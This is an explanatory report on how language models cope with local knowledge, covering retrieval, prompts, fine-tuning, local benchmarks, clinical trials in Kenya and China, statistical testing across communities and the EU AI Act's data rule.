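The model can thus do much better than a coin toss on a fact that appears in no text, so models do not always fail outside their training data. But its answer is still a guess, and would be wrong for about one such village in six.

The estimate also depends on how customs spread. Villages that share a religion and marry into each other's families probably have similar funerals, but a village might keep its own custom to set itself apart from its neighbours. A model can guess better if it knows the reason for a custom. Suppose guests bring food in one village because a bereaved family doesn't cook for three days. If the model knows that a second village has the same rule about cooking, it can much more safely guess that guests bring food there too.

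The one physics problem that Astra failed with web search has a similar structure. It gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues note that the person who sets such a problem starts from the equation and so has information that the solver lacks. None of the five systems solved the problem. The solution also relied on some wordplay in the question, so this single failure is weak evidence about inference in general.

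A solver can check whether a proposed equation reproduces the curve, but a model that guesses "food" has no similar way to check its answer, and it may sound just as confident about the village that does things differently.

Researchers could test how well models make such guesses by removing every document about certain customs from a model's training text, leaving in documents about related customs, and then asking the model about the missing ones. The test should also record the model's confidence. If a model is right 83% of the time and its stated confidence is about 83%, the visitor could use that figure to decide whether to ask someone in the village first.

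### Other sources for a missing fact

A model can get information that its training text lacks from other sources. A user can paste the relevant rule into the prompt, but the main solution for local rules is retrieval, where the system looks up the rule itself. The model can also ask a tenant which state they live in.

A model can sometimes learn about an unfamiliar task by acting and watching what happens. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with simple puzzle games that the player has to learn by playing. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the test's official software, and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other condensed the record of a long game. The model's weights were the same both times, so the lower score came partly from losing track of what it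 had learned about each game.

The premise does hold for a chatbot that can't search, has no relevant document and doesn't ask questions. It also nearly holds for facts nobody has recorded. No search engine can find the village's funeral custom, so someone who knows it has to tell the model or write it down.

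## Supplying local context through prompts, retrieval and local training

Users and developers can supply local context that was missing from a model's training or from the question. The methods range in effort from adding a place name to a question to training a model on billions of tokens of local text, and they fix different failures. Naming the state helps a model that has learned New York's deposit deadline but answers with California's, but it doesn't help a model that never learned New York's.

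### Naming the place

Adding "I rent in Brooklyn" to a question takes almost no effort. A housing charity in Brooklyn can supply this context for every user by stating in the model's standing instructions that all questions come from New York tenants. An app could instead guess the location from the user's internet connection, but it would guess wrongly for someone in New Jersey asking on behalf of a parent in Queens.

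Naming the place in a prompt does not always lead a model to give the local answer. The small models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained usually failed to switch to the named country's answer, whether or not their training text included country labels.

A place name can also be too general. "New York" doesn't indicate whether an apartment is rent-stabilised, and a hospital's name doesn't help a model that has never been given that hospital's protocols.

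### Putting the documents in the prompt

Pasting the text of the rule into the prompt supplies a missing fact directly. It can also help with unfamiliar wording if the documents include something like a hospital's own list of abbreviations. But the model then has to learn from the text it was just given, and until recently models did this poorly.

The main evidence comes from CL-bench, a test by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) of the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University. It has 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks based on them. Experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and altered some real material, such as scientific definitions. They took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. A model that relied on what it learned in training would therefore fail, and one model tested without the documents solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

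Each task comes with a list of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and the model must meet all of them to solve the task. GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks, while the average across models was 17.2%. Most failed answers contained more than one type of error. GPT-5.1 ignored information in the documents in 55.3% of its failed answers, misused it in 61.5%, and broke a formatting instruction in 35.3%.

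Models did much better when the documents set out legal rules, as a reference manual does, than when they had to weigh evidence and give legal advice. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks with rule-based documents, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. For one model, the gap between the two kinds of task was more than 25 percentage points. The deposit question is mostly of the easier kind, since a statute states the deadline in a sentence.

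The all-or-nothing scoring makes models look worse than many users would find them. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, ran GPT-5.1 again at a lower reasoning setting. It solved 22.55% of the tasks but met 76% of the individual requirements. If it had met each requirement independently with that probability, its chance of completing a task with 17 of them would have been

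$$0.76^{17}\approx 1\%$$

The actual rate is far higher, partly because some tasks have few requirements and partly because failures cluster in the harder tasks.

### Local rules that the question doesn't mention

Zhong and colleagues also looked at which requirements the models missed. In one example, a user gives a model a long manual and asks it to log anything unusual in a stream of events. The model detects a missing event number but leaves out the exact warning phrase that the manual requires in the log when this happens.

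Of the answers that failed on a single requirement, 75.3% broke a local rule about format, order, checks or completeness. Only 23.3% of such rules could be inferred from the user's question, though 95.5% could be traced to the material in the prompt. Searching the material for passages that resemble the question is therefore a poor way to find them. The best of twelve established methods for searching, reorganising or checking the material improved on the plain prompt by less than a point.

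A simpler procedure worked better. The model first lists every local rule its answer must obey, then writes the answer, checks it against the list and fixes any violations. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.55% to 28.14%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%. A general critique of similar length brought no gain, and a list of rules from a different task made the results worse than no list, so the benefit didn't come just from extra computation.

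These models are no longer current. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks test results, reports that GPT-5.4 took the lead on CL-bench in May 2026 with 27.9%. The newsletter mentions no special procedure.

A similar test suggests that newer models are considerably better. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) measures whether AI agents can do office tasks while following a company handbook of about 100 pages. The best models completed about 22% of the tasks when the test came out in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later completed 36.2%. By late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 52.3%, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which lists results for several workplace tests. Even with the handbook, it still failed nearly half of the tasks.

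### A deposit question, from retrieval to answer

The tenancy laws of all the American states are together too long to paste into every prompt. Even one 100-page handbook is roughly 60,000 tokens. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, including the handbook in 10,000 prompts would cost $600, while including five 300-token passages chosen by retrieval software in each prompt would cost $15. Many providers charge less for text that repeats from one prompt to the next.

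A common design splits the documents into passages and turns each into an embedding (a list of numbers). It does the same with the question, then ranks the passages by

$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

where $q$ and $d$ are the embeddings of the question and the passage. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. This creates a difficulty for local questions, because the California and New York passages on deposits are about the same thing and use many of the same words. Similarity alone may not separate them.

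Suppose a tenant writes, "I moved out of my place in Brooklyn on 20 June 2026. When do I get my deposit back?" To answer, the system has to do four things correctly.

1. **Identify the jurisdiction.** Brooklyn is in New York City, so New York State's rules apply. The system should also ask whether the apartment is rent-stabilised. If the tenant hadn't named the place, it should ask about that first.
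2. **Find the current provision.** The software should discard passages from other states before it compares meanings. It also needs the version in force in June 2026, since a guide written before 15 November 2025 would miss the change for rent-stabilised tenants.
3. **Read it correctly.** The 14 days run from the day the tenant leaves, which may not be the day the lease ends.
4. **Apply it.** Fourteen days after 20 June is 4 July. That is a public holiday, so the system should check whether another law extends the deadline.

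If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all four succeed is

$$0.95^4\approx 81\%$$

Nearly one tenant in five would get an answer containing an error. To reach 95% overall, each of the four steps would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time. The weakest step limits the overall success rate most. If the search finds the right provision only 70% of the time, the overall rate falls to 60%, and perfecting the other three steps would raise it only to 70%.

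Multiplying the success rates of the steps can underestimate how often the whole chain succeeds. Two errors may cancel out, as when the system picks the wrong state but that state also allows 14 days. A later step can also catch an earlier mistake. For example, a model can reject a passage headed "California Civil Code" and search again. If such checks caught half the errors at every step, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time and the whole chain about 90%.

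Retrieval can supply a missing fact if somebody has written it down, and filtering results by place can stop the model from using another state's rule. The search can fail when a question uses unfamiliar wording. For example, searching a general collection for a Sydney tenant's "bond" may return pages about bail or government debt, so some systems have a model rewrite the question before searching.

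### What tests of retrieval tools have found

By 2024, companies were selling legal research tools with retrieval, and some claimed that their tools avoided invented citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated on 17–33% of questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools did better than GPT-4 without retrieval. Some of the tools' errors came from real authorities that didn't apply, for instance because they were from the wrong jurisdiction. Such errors correspond to a failure at the first or second step above.

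Those products have since changed, so the percentages are only of historical interest. In the 2026 test on New South Wales tenancy law, checking that the retrieved law fitted the tenant's situation removed some of the serious faults, which suggests that the same steps were weak.

Professional work takes more than looking up the right facts, and agents that have the relevant files still leave much of it undone. In one test listed by Surge AI, agents get 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files and have to spot issues that the client may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, met at least 95% of the requirements in only 10.8% of its attempts. On a healthcare test that covers clinical, pharmacy, insurance and compliance work, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48.3%. Neither score is broken down by place, so we can't tell from them whether a clinic in Idaho would get worse help than one in California.

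### Hospitals that add their own protocols

Some hospitals are connecting general models to their own documents. *Hospitals Follow Banks' Playbook for Taming Generic AI*, a trade press article from PYMNTS, describes three such projects. One is at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, which announced a partnership with OpenAI on 28 July 2026. The system will summarise medical studies and guidelines for staff, with citations, and Sheba plans to add its own protocols and policies.

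Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles announced a similar plan in May with OpenEvidence, a company that makes an AI search tool for doctors. The hospital wants clinicians to see its own care pathways next to the published literature. Mount Sinai, a seven-hospital network in New York, had signed with OpenEvidence two months earlier, though PYMNTS describes that deal as giving access to guidelines and published research.

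PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's models will not be trained on Sheba's data, so the article's summary of these projects as a bet on models "trained on their own protocols" is misleading in Sheba's case. The protocols will presumably reach the model through the prompt, as in any retrieval system, which would let Sheba replace an outdated protocol without retraining the model.

The article describes plans and hopes but reports no measured results. A hospital could test the idea cheaply by collecting a few hundred questions from its own wards, asking the model each question with and without the protocols, and having senior staff mark the answers without knowing which ones were produced with the protocols.

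Protocols should help a model answer questions such as which antibiotic the hospital recommends first, but they would help little with the prediction tasks at NYU Langone, which depend on unwritten patterns.

### Training on local examples

Fine-tuning can teach a model such patterns because it trains the model on past cases and their outcomes. It can also teach local wording, such as how a ward's doctors abbreviate, from a few thousand notes. Its main drawback is that it needs labelled examples, which are often scarcest at the institutions that most need fine-tuning. Local fine-tuning helped ClinicLLM most at the hospital with the fewest training notes, but the model still predicted poorly there.

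For a rule such as the deposit deadline, fine-tuning is usually a bad choice. Training a model on questions from New York tenants would make it more likely to assume New York when a question leaves out the state, but a charity that serves only New York could get much of that benefit from one line in the model's instructions. If the legislature changed the deadline, a charity that had fine-tuned its model would have to retrain it to remove the old number, whereas replacing a document in a retrieval system would take minutes.

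Continued pretraining needs no labels, but it needs far more text. A town archive of 10,000 pages holds perhaps 6 million tokens, while the German medical models described earlier trained on 9.5 billion, about 1,600 times as much. A small community hasn't written enough for this method to work in the same way, although developers could train on the same text several times or mix it with text from similar places. For a large field with its own language, such as Brazilian law, the method has brought real gains, though it doesn't supply the place a question comes from.

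| Remedy | Unfamiliar wording | Missing fact | Fact from the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the place | Sometimes, if a term is regional | No | Often |
| Documents in the prompt | Yes, if they explain the terms | Yes | Usually |
| Retrieval | Only if the search copes with the wording | Yes, if the fact is on file | Yes, if the search filters by place |
| Fine-tuning on local examples | Yes | Partly, until the fact changes | Yes, for a service in one place |
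| Continued pretraining | Yes | Partly, if the text repeats the fact often | Not by itself |

It makes sense to start at the top of the table and move down only when a cheaper method fails a test on real local questions. The methods also combine well. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model to read its notes and use retrieval for its drug list. Min and colleagues' experiments suggest that a good searchable datastore can make up for a lot of missing training text.

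### Knowledge that is scattered or unwritten

Prompts, retrieval and local training are easiest to use when local knowledge is in well-organized documents, but much of it isn't. For example, the night nurses may have agreed in a group chat to call one surgeon before another, then changed their minds two weeks later.

*CL-bench Life* (2026) tests models on everyday material like this. Its 405 tasks draw on group chats, personal notes and activity logs. In one, the model has to work out the final date, venue and guest list for a book club dinner from a long chat. As in the original test, a model failed a task if it missed a single requirement. GPT-5.4 did best, solving 19.3% of tasks, and ten models averaged 13.8%. In group chats, they often confused who had said what. The length of the material didn't explain the failures well, so a model that can read longer prompts won't necessarily do better.

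Some knowledge shows only in what people do. Electra Japonas, an executive at a company that sells contract software, describes this in the sponsored article *Why Legal AI Keeps Getting Context Wrong*. When lawyers review a contract, they draw on what their organisation has accepted before and what the other side is likely to refuse, and most of that is unwritten. Uploading a few old contracts gives the model a small and perhaps unrepresentative sample, and the model may treat a concession that someone once made under pressure as company policy. Japonas has a commercial interest in this argument, since the company sells an alternative to uploading contracts one by one, but the sampling problem is real.

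More past cases would help with the sampling, but the model must then find the pattern in them. Models did worst on the CL-bench tasks that required them to discover rules from data or work within a simulated environment. The average score was 11.8%, and even GPT-5.1 scored only 18.1%. With enough labelled cases, fine-tuning is likely to work better.

If local knowledge exists only on paper, someone has to scan it and check the result, which is slow for handwritten registers but otherwise straightforward. Someone also has to ask people about what they know but nobody has recorded, and write down their answers. A written description of a village's funeral custom is one person's account on one day, and it will slowly go out of date unless somebody in the village keeps correcting it.

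### Knowledge that a community may not want to share

A community may also have good reasons to keep its knowledge out of a model. Some Aboriginal Australian communities restrict certain ceremonial knowledge to people who have been initiated. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, and a tenants' union may not want landlords to read its advice on negotiating with them. In such cases the model is meant to lack this knowledge, and a search engine that was better at finding it would do harm.

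These methods differ in how much control they leave with the owners of the information. Training puts the information into the weights, where nobody can easily find or delete it, and anyone who can use the model may be able to extract it. With retrieval, the community can keep the documents on its own computers, decide who may search them and remove one later. But if the model runs elsewhere, the company that operates it receives each retrieved passage. Running a small open model on a local machine avoids this, but its reasoning is weaker.

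For restricted knowledge, the most useful thing a model can learn may be whom to ask. It would then give a visitor who asks about a ceremony the contact details of the community's office, and an elder could decide what to tell the visitor.

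## Using one model across many communities

A good average can hide a model's failures in one community. Suppose that 95% of users get the right answer 92% of the time. The other 5% live in a region that the training text covers thinly, and they get the right answer 60% of the time. The average is

$$0.95\times 92\%+0.05\times 60\%=90.4\%$$

Suppose 10,000 people each ask a model one question, and 500 of them are from one region. The model gives 960 wrong answers, 200 of them to people from that region. Someone choosing a model for the region would see an overall accuracy of 90.4% and expect about one wrong answer in ten, but the true rate there is four in ten.

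The average also gives the developer little reason to fix the problem. Bringing the small group up to 92% would raise the reported figure by 1.6 points, but so would raising everyone else from 92% to about 93.7%, which may be easier.

Complaints may not reveal the failure either. A tenancy lawyer in Sydney would notice that a model had cited the wrong section of an act, but a tenant who can't afford a lawyer probably wouldn't. The people who depend most on the model may therefore be the least likely to report its mistakes.

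### Why a test in one place is weak evidence for another

A test measures how well a model answers questions like the ones in it. More questions from the same place make that measurement more precise, but they don't show how much accuracy varies between places. Suppose that a model's accuracy varies from town to town with a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure). The difference between two randomly chosen towns then has a standard deviation of

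$$\sqrt{5^2+5^2}\approx 7.1\text{ points}$$

If the model scores 85% in one town, its accuracy in another could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 99%, even if the first town's test had a million questions. Testing in ten towns would be far more useful, because it would show how much accuracy varies between towns.

Real differences can be bigger than this. For example, ClinicLLM was useful at two New York hospitals but almost useless at another in the same health system.

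### How to test a model locally

The people who will use a model, or deal with its mistakes, are usually the best ones to write the test questions. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios that 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties wrote about the kinds of patients they see. Five models and 51 Kenyan doctors, more than half of them with under a year's experience, answered 507 scenarios. Six Kenyan family physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing where each came from.

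The models scored higher than the doctors on nine of eleven qualities. They averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 for following medical guidelines, while the doctors averaged 2.86. Each model's prompt stated that it was advising a nurse in Kenya, so the result doesn't show what happens when a user leaves out the country. Written cases are also easier to assess than patients, because a nurse has already picked out the relevant facts.

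Question writers should use the language they work in. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected questions that 101 community health workers in Rwanda recorded in Kinyarwanda. On a five-point scale, four general models scored on average only 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, and still outscored local clinicians. Meditron, an open medical model, produced unusable text in Kinyarwanda. The scores may slightly overstate how well the models would do in real use, because nurses removed 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings for faults, such as missing details or poor sound, that a working service would also encounter.

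The number of questions depends on how precise the result must be. For an expected accuracy $p$ and a margin of error $m$, with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Estimating an accuracy of about 80% therefore takes 246 questions to get within 5 points and 62 to get within 10. Each group whose accuracy is reported separately needs a sample of that size. A random sample of 246 users in the opening example would include only about 12 from the small group, so the tester has to recruit more of them deliberately. Mwaniki and colleagues had at most 46 scenarios for each area of nursing, so they could measure an accuracy of 80% only to within about 12 points.

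The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If they come from a few clinics, they will resemble each other, and the test may need twice as many questions. Detecting rare dangerous answers also requires a larger sample. If reviewers find none among 246 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

The tester should choose the groups before seeing any results. The most useful divisions are those that could change the right answer or the wording of the question, such as region, language, type of clinic or type of tenancy. With 20 groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one group's true accuracy lies outside its 95% margin of error, so the tester should draw a second sample from any group with a surprisingly bad result.

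Local testing is affordable if it uses samples instead of checking everything. Rutunda and colleagues paid expert reviewers $9.17 per assessment, so two reviewers could mark 246 answers for about $4,500. But Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, and reviewing one question from each every working day would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the reviewers' rate.

### Penda Health's assistant in Kenya

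The most thorough field evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name and displays the model's advice.

In the version Penda introduced in early 2024, officers had to click a button to get advice, and the model had no special training or documents on Kenyan medicine. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers used this version. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the visits, but 7.8% of the responses contained a potentially harmful recommendation.

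Some of the mistakes involved local context. The model read "FGC" in a note as "female genital circumcision", when the officer meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. The first mistake involved unfamiliar wording, while the second involved applying a rule in the wrong place.

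Officers were not good at telling helpful advice from harmful advice. By the researchers' count, they followed 58% of the harmful recommendations, at least in part, but only 22% of the helpful ones. The 58% probably overstates how often the model misled them. In most of the cases that reviewers rated as major concerns, the model had missed or endorsed a mistake already in the notes, so an officer who left the mistake in place appeared to be following bad advice. Even so, the officers were trained clinicians seeing patients in person, and a patient using a chatbot alone would have less to check its advice against.

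Penda then rebuilt the tool so that, from January 2025, it ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Officers had to acknowledge a red signal before continuing. Penda adapted the tool to Kenya entirely through the prompt, which described local diseases, the clinics' protocols and the relevant guidelines, and gave examples of what should trigger each colour. Staff also stopped the tool from recommending tests that the clinics didn't have.

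*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics, where Penda had randomly given the tool to half of the officers. Physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The approximate error rates below come from dividing the study's absolute reduction in errors by its relative reduction.

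| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The tool would prevent about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Much of this benefit depended on how Penda introduced the tool. In the first month, before managers began coaching officers, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

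OpenAI paid for the study and several of its staff co-wrote it, though the raters were blinded, which limits the scope for bias. The raters' reliance on written notes is a more serious concern. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. The study also didn't test the tool with and without its Kenyan instructions, so it can't show how much the local adaptation helped.

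*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial again assigned the tool at random, and the results cover about 9,300 patients whom 103 officers saw between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

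Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, possibly because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the other group. If clinics like that one already had higher failure rates, the raw average would hide a benefit from the tool.

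The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but could easily have missed a smaller effect. The estimated effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Gains in the documented quality of care were clearer. The odds that experts would judge a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the tool, and the reviewers attributed no serious harm to it.

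Some benefits may also take longer than fourteen days to appear. An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A defect like that might cause no trouble for weeks, so missing it might not have counted as a treatment failure.

Together, the studies are strong evidence that a general model can help in a place that its training text probably covers thinly. Most of the medicine that an officer in Nairobi needs is the same elsewhere, and Penda could write much of the rest into a prompt. There is still no proof that the tool makes patients healthier. Penda is also a well-equipped private company with regular audits, so a rural public clinic might have more errors to prevent but be less able to act on the advice.

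### A chatbot in two Chinese hospitals

In China, many patients go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral from a general practitioner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see the specialist and writes the specialist a report. The trial covered 2,069 people at two hospitals in western China.

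Specialists spent an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes with those who hadn't. Including the time spent reading the reports, specialists saved about 24% of their time. Patients who had used PreA rated ease of communication with the doctor 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for those who hadn't. These gains matter in crowded hospitals, although the trial didn't test whether patients recovered faster.

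PreA is a small OpenAI model that the researchers adapted with the help of patients, community health workers, nurses and doctors from 11 provinces. In a separate experiment with simulated patients, they fine-tuned a copy on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics. The fine-tuning lowered its average score for diagnosis from 4.67 to 2.47 out of 5, and in 30% of cases it gave no diagnosis when it should have.

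The fine-tuned model had learned how overworked doctors behave in consultations of two to four minutes, including their omissions and unfriendly tone. Local data show what people do, which may not be what they want a model to do. The comparison favours the original PreA, because the researchers had refined it against similar scoring criteria, and 515 conversations are very few. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that local examples are good ones.

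### General models, local models and community control

The best argument for one strong general model is that everyone shares the cost of building it and benefits when it improves. A local organisation only has to maintain its own documents and instructions. Because Penda relied on a prompt, it could replace GPT-4o with a newer model without training anything, though it would need to repeat its safety tests. In the trial, running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, or about $16,000 a year for Penda's 400,000 annual visits, not counting software development and staff training.

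This approach is spreading. The Borgen Project reports that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million investment in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda. But a clinic that relies on a foreign company's model has little say if the company raises the price, changes the model or withdraws it.

Supporters of locally or nationally built models argue that developers abroad will always put larger markets first. A local developer can choose training text in neglected languages, keep sensitive records in the country and design for poor internet connections. A local model could also split local words into fewer tokens. In the Rwandan study, the models' answers in Kinyarwanda used 30% more tokens than those in English, so they cost about a quarter more.

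Local developers can adapt an existing model instead of training their own from scratch. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, fine-tuned a version of Llama on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) found that the fine-tuned model scored 4.9% higher overall than the original on 100 questions. The evaluators work for HelpMum, and their comparison does not show whether a stronger general model with Nigerian guidelines in its prompt would have done better.

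A model built locally may still not suit local users. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on a tablet. Its intended users work in Swahili, but its developers have so far built and tested it only in English and have not yet tried it with nurses or midwives. A national model can also work poorly for some communities within the country, just as a global model can for some countries.

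Supporters of a third position want each community to control its own data, write the tests and decide which errors are unacceptable, whichever model it uses. A tenants' union that takes cases to court, for example, may object to a citation to the wrong subsection of a law that the model's developer may regard as a trivial error.

It can be hard to decide who speaks for a community. Landlords and tenants in one town may want different things from a housing chatbot, and the people with time to attend meetings may not be typical. PreA's developers consulted many local people, but a community has control only if it can see the results for its own members and stop the service when those results are bad.

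| | General model with local information | Locally or nationally built model | Community control of data and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per use, plus the work of keeping documents current | High from scratch, lower for fine-tuning an open model | Paid time for question writers and reviewers |
| Quality | Strong reasoning, but weak where local knowledge is unwritten | Can be better in neglected languages or on patterns in local records, if the data are good | Reveals failures, but someone still has to fix them |
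| Accountability | Developer is often abroad and can change the model | Developer is closer to users but may overlook small groups | Strong if the community can stop the service |

When a task depends on rules and guidelines that someone can write down, the evidence favours starting with a general model. Building a local model makes more sense if the general model fails a local test even with the right documents, or if the data can't leave the institution. Either kind of model needs a local test, and the community should have a say in what counts as passing.

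### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union has made part of this a legal duty. Under Article 10(4) of its AI Act, the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system must take account of the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it, as far as the system's purpose requires. A company selling software that assesses loan applicants in rural Romania, for example, couldn't assume that data about borrowers in German cities were suitable.

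The rule does not apply yet. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

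Article 10(4) sets no minimum accuracy for each community and no sample size. It also doesn't cover most everyday uses of a chatbot, such as answering a tenant's question about a deposit, because they would not normally count as high-risk. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's general model may be unable to inspect the pretraining data, but it can choose test data from the places where employers will use the tool.

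Other countries may have no such rule for similar tools. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so an ethics committee, other public authorities and an independent safety board oversaw the trial.
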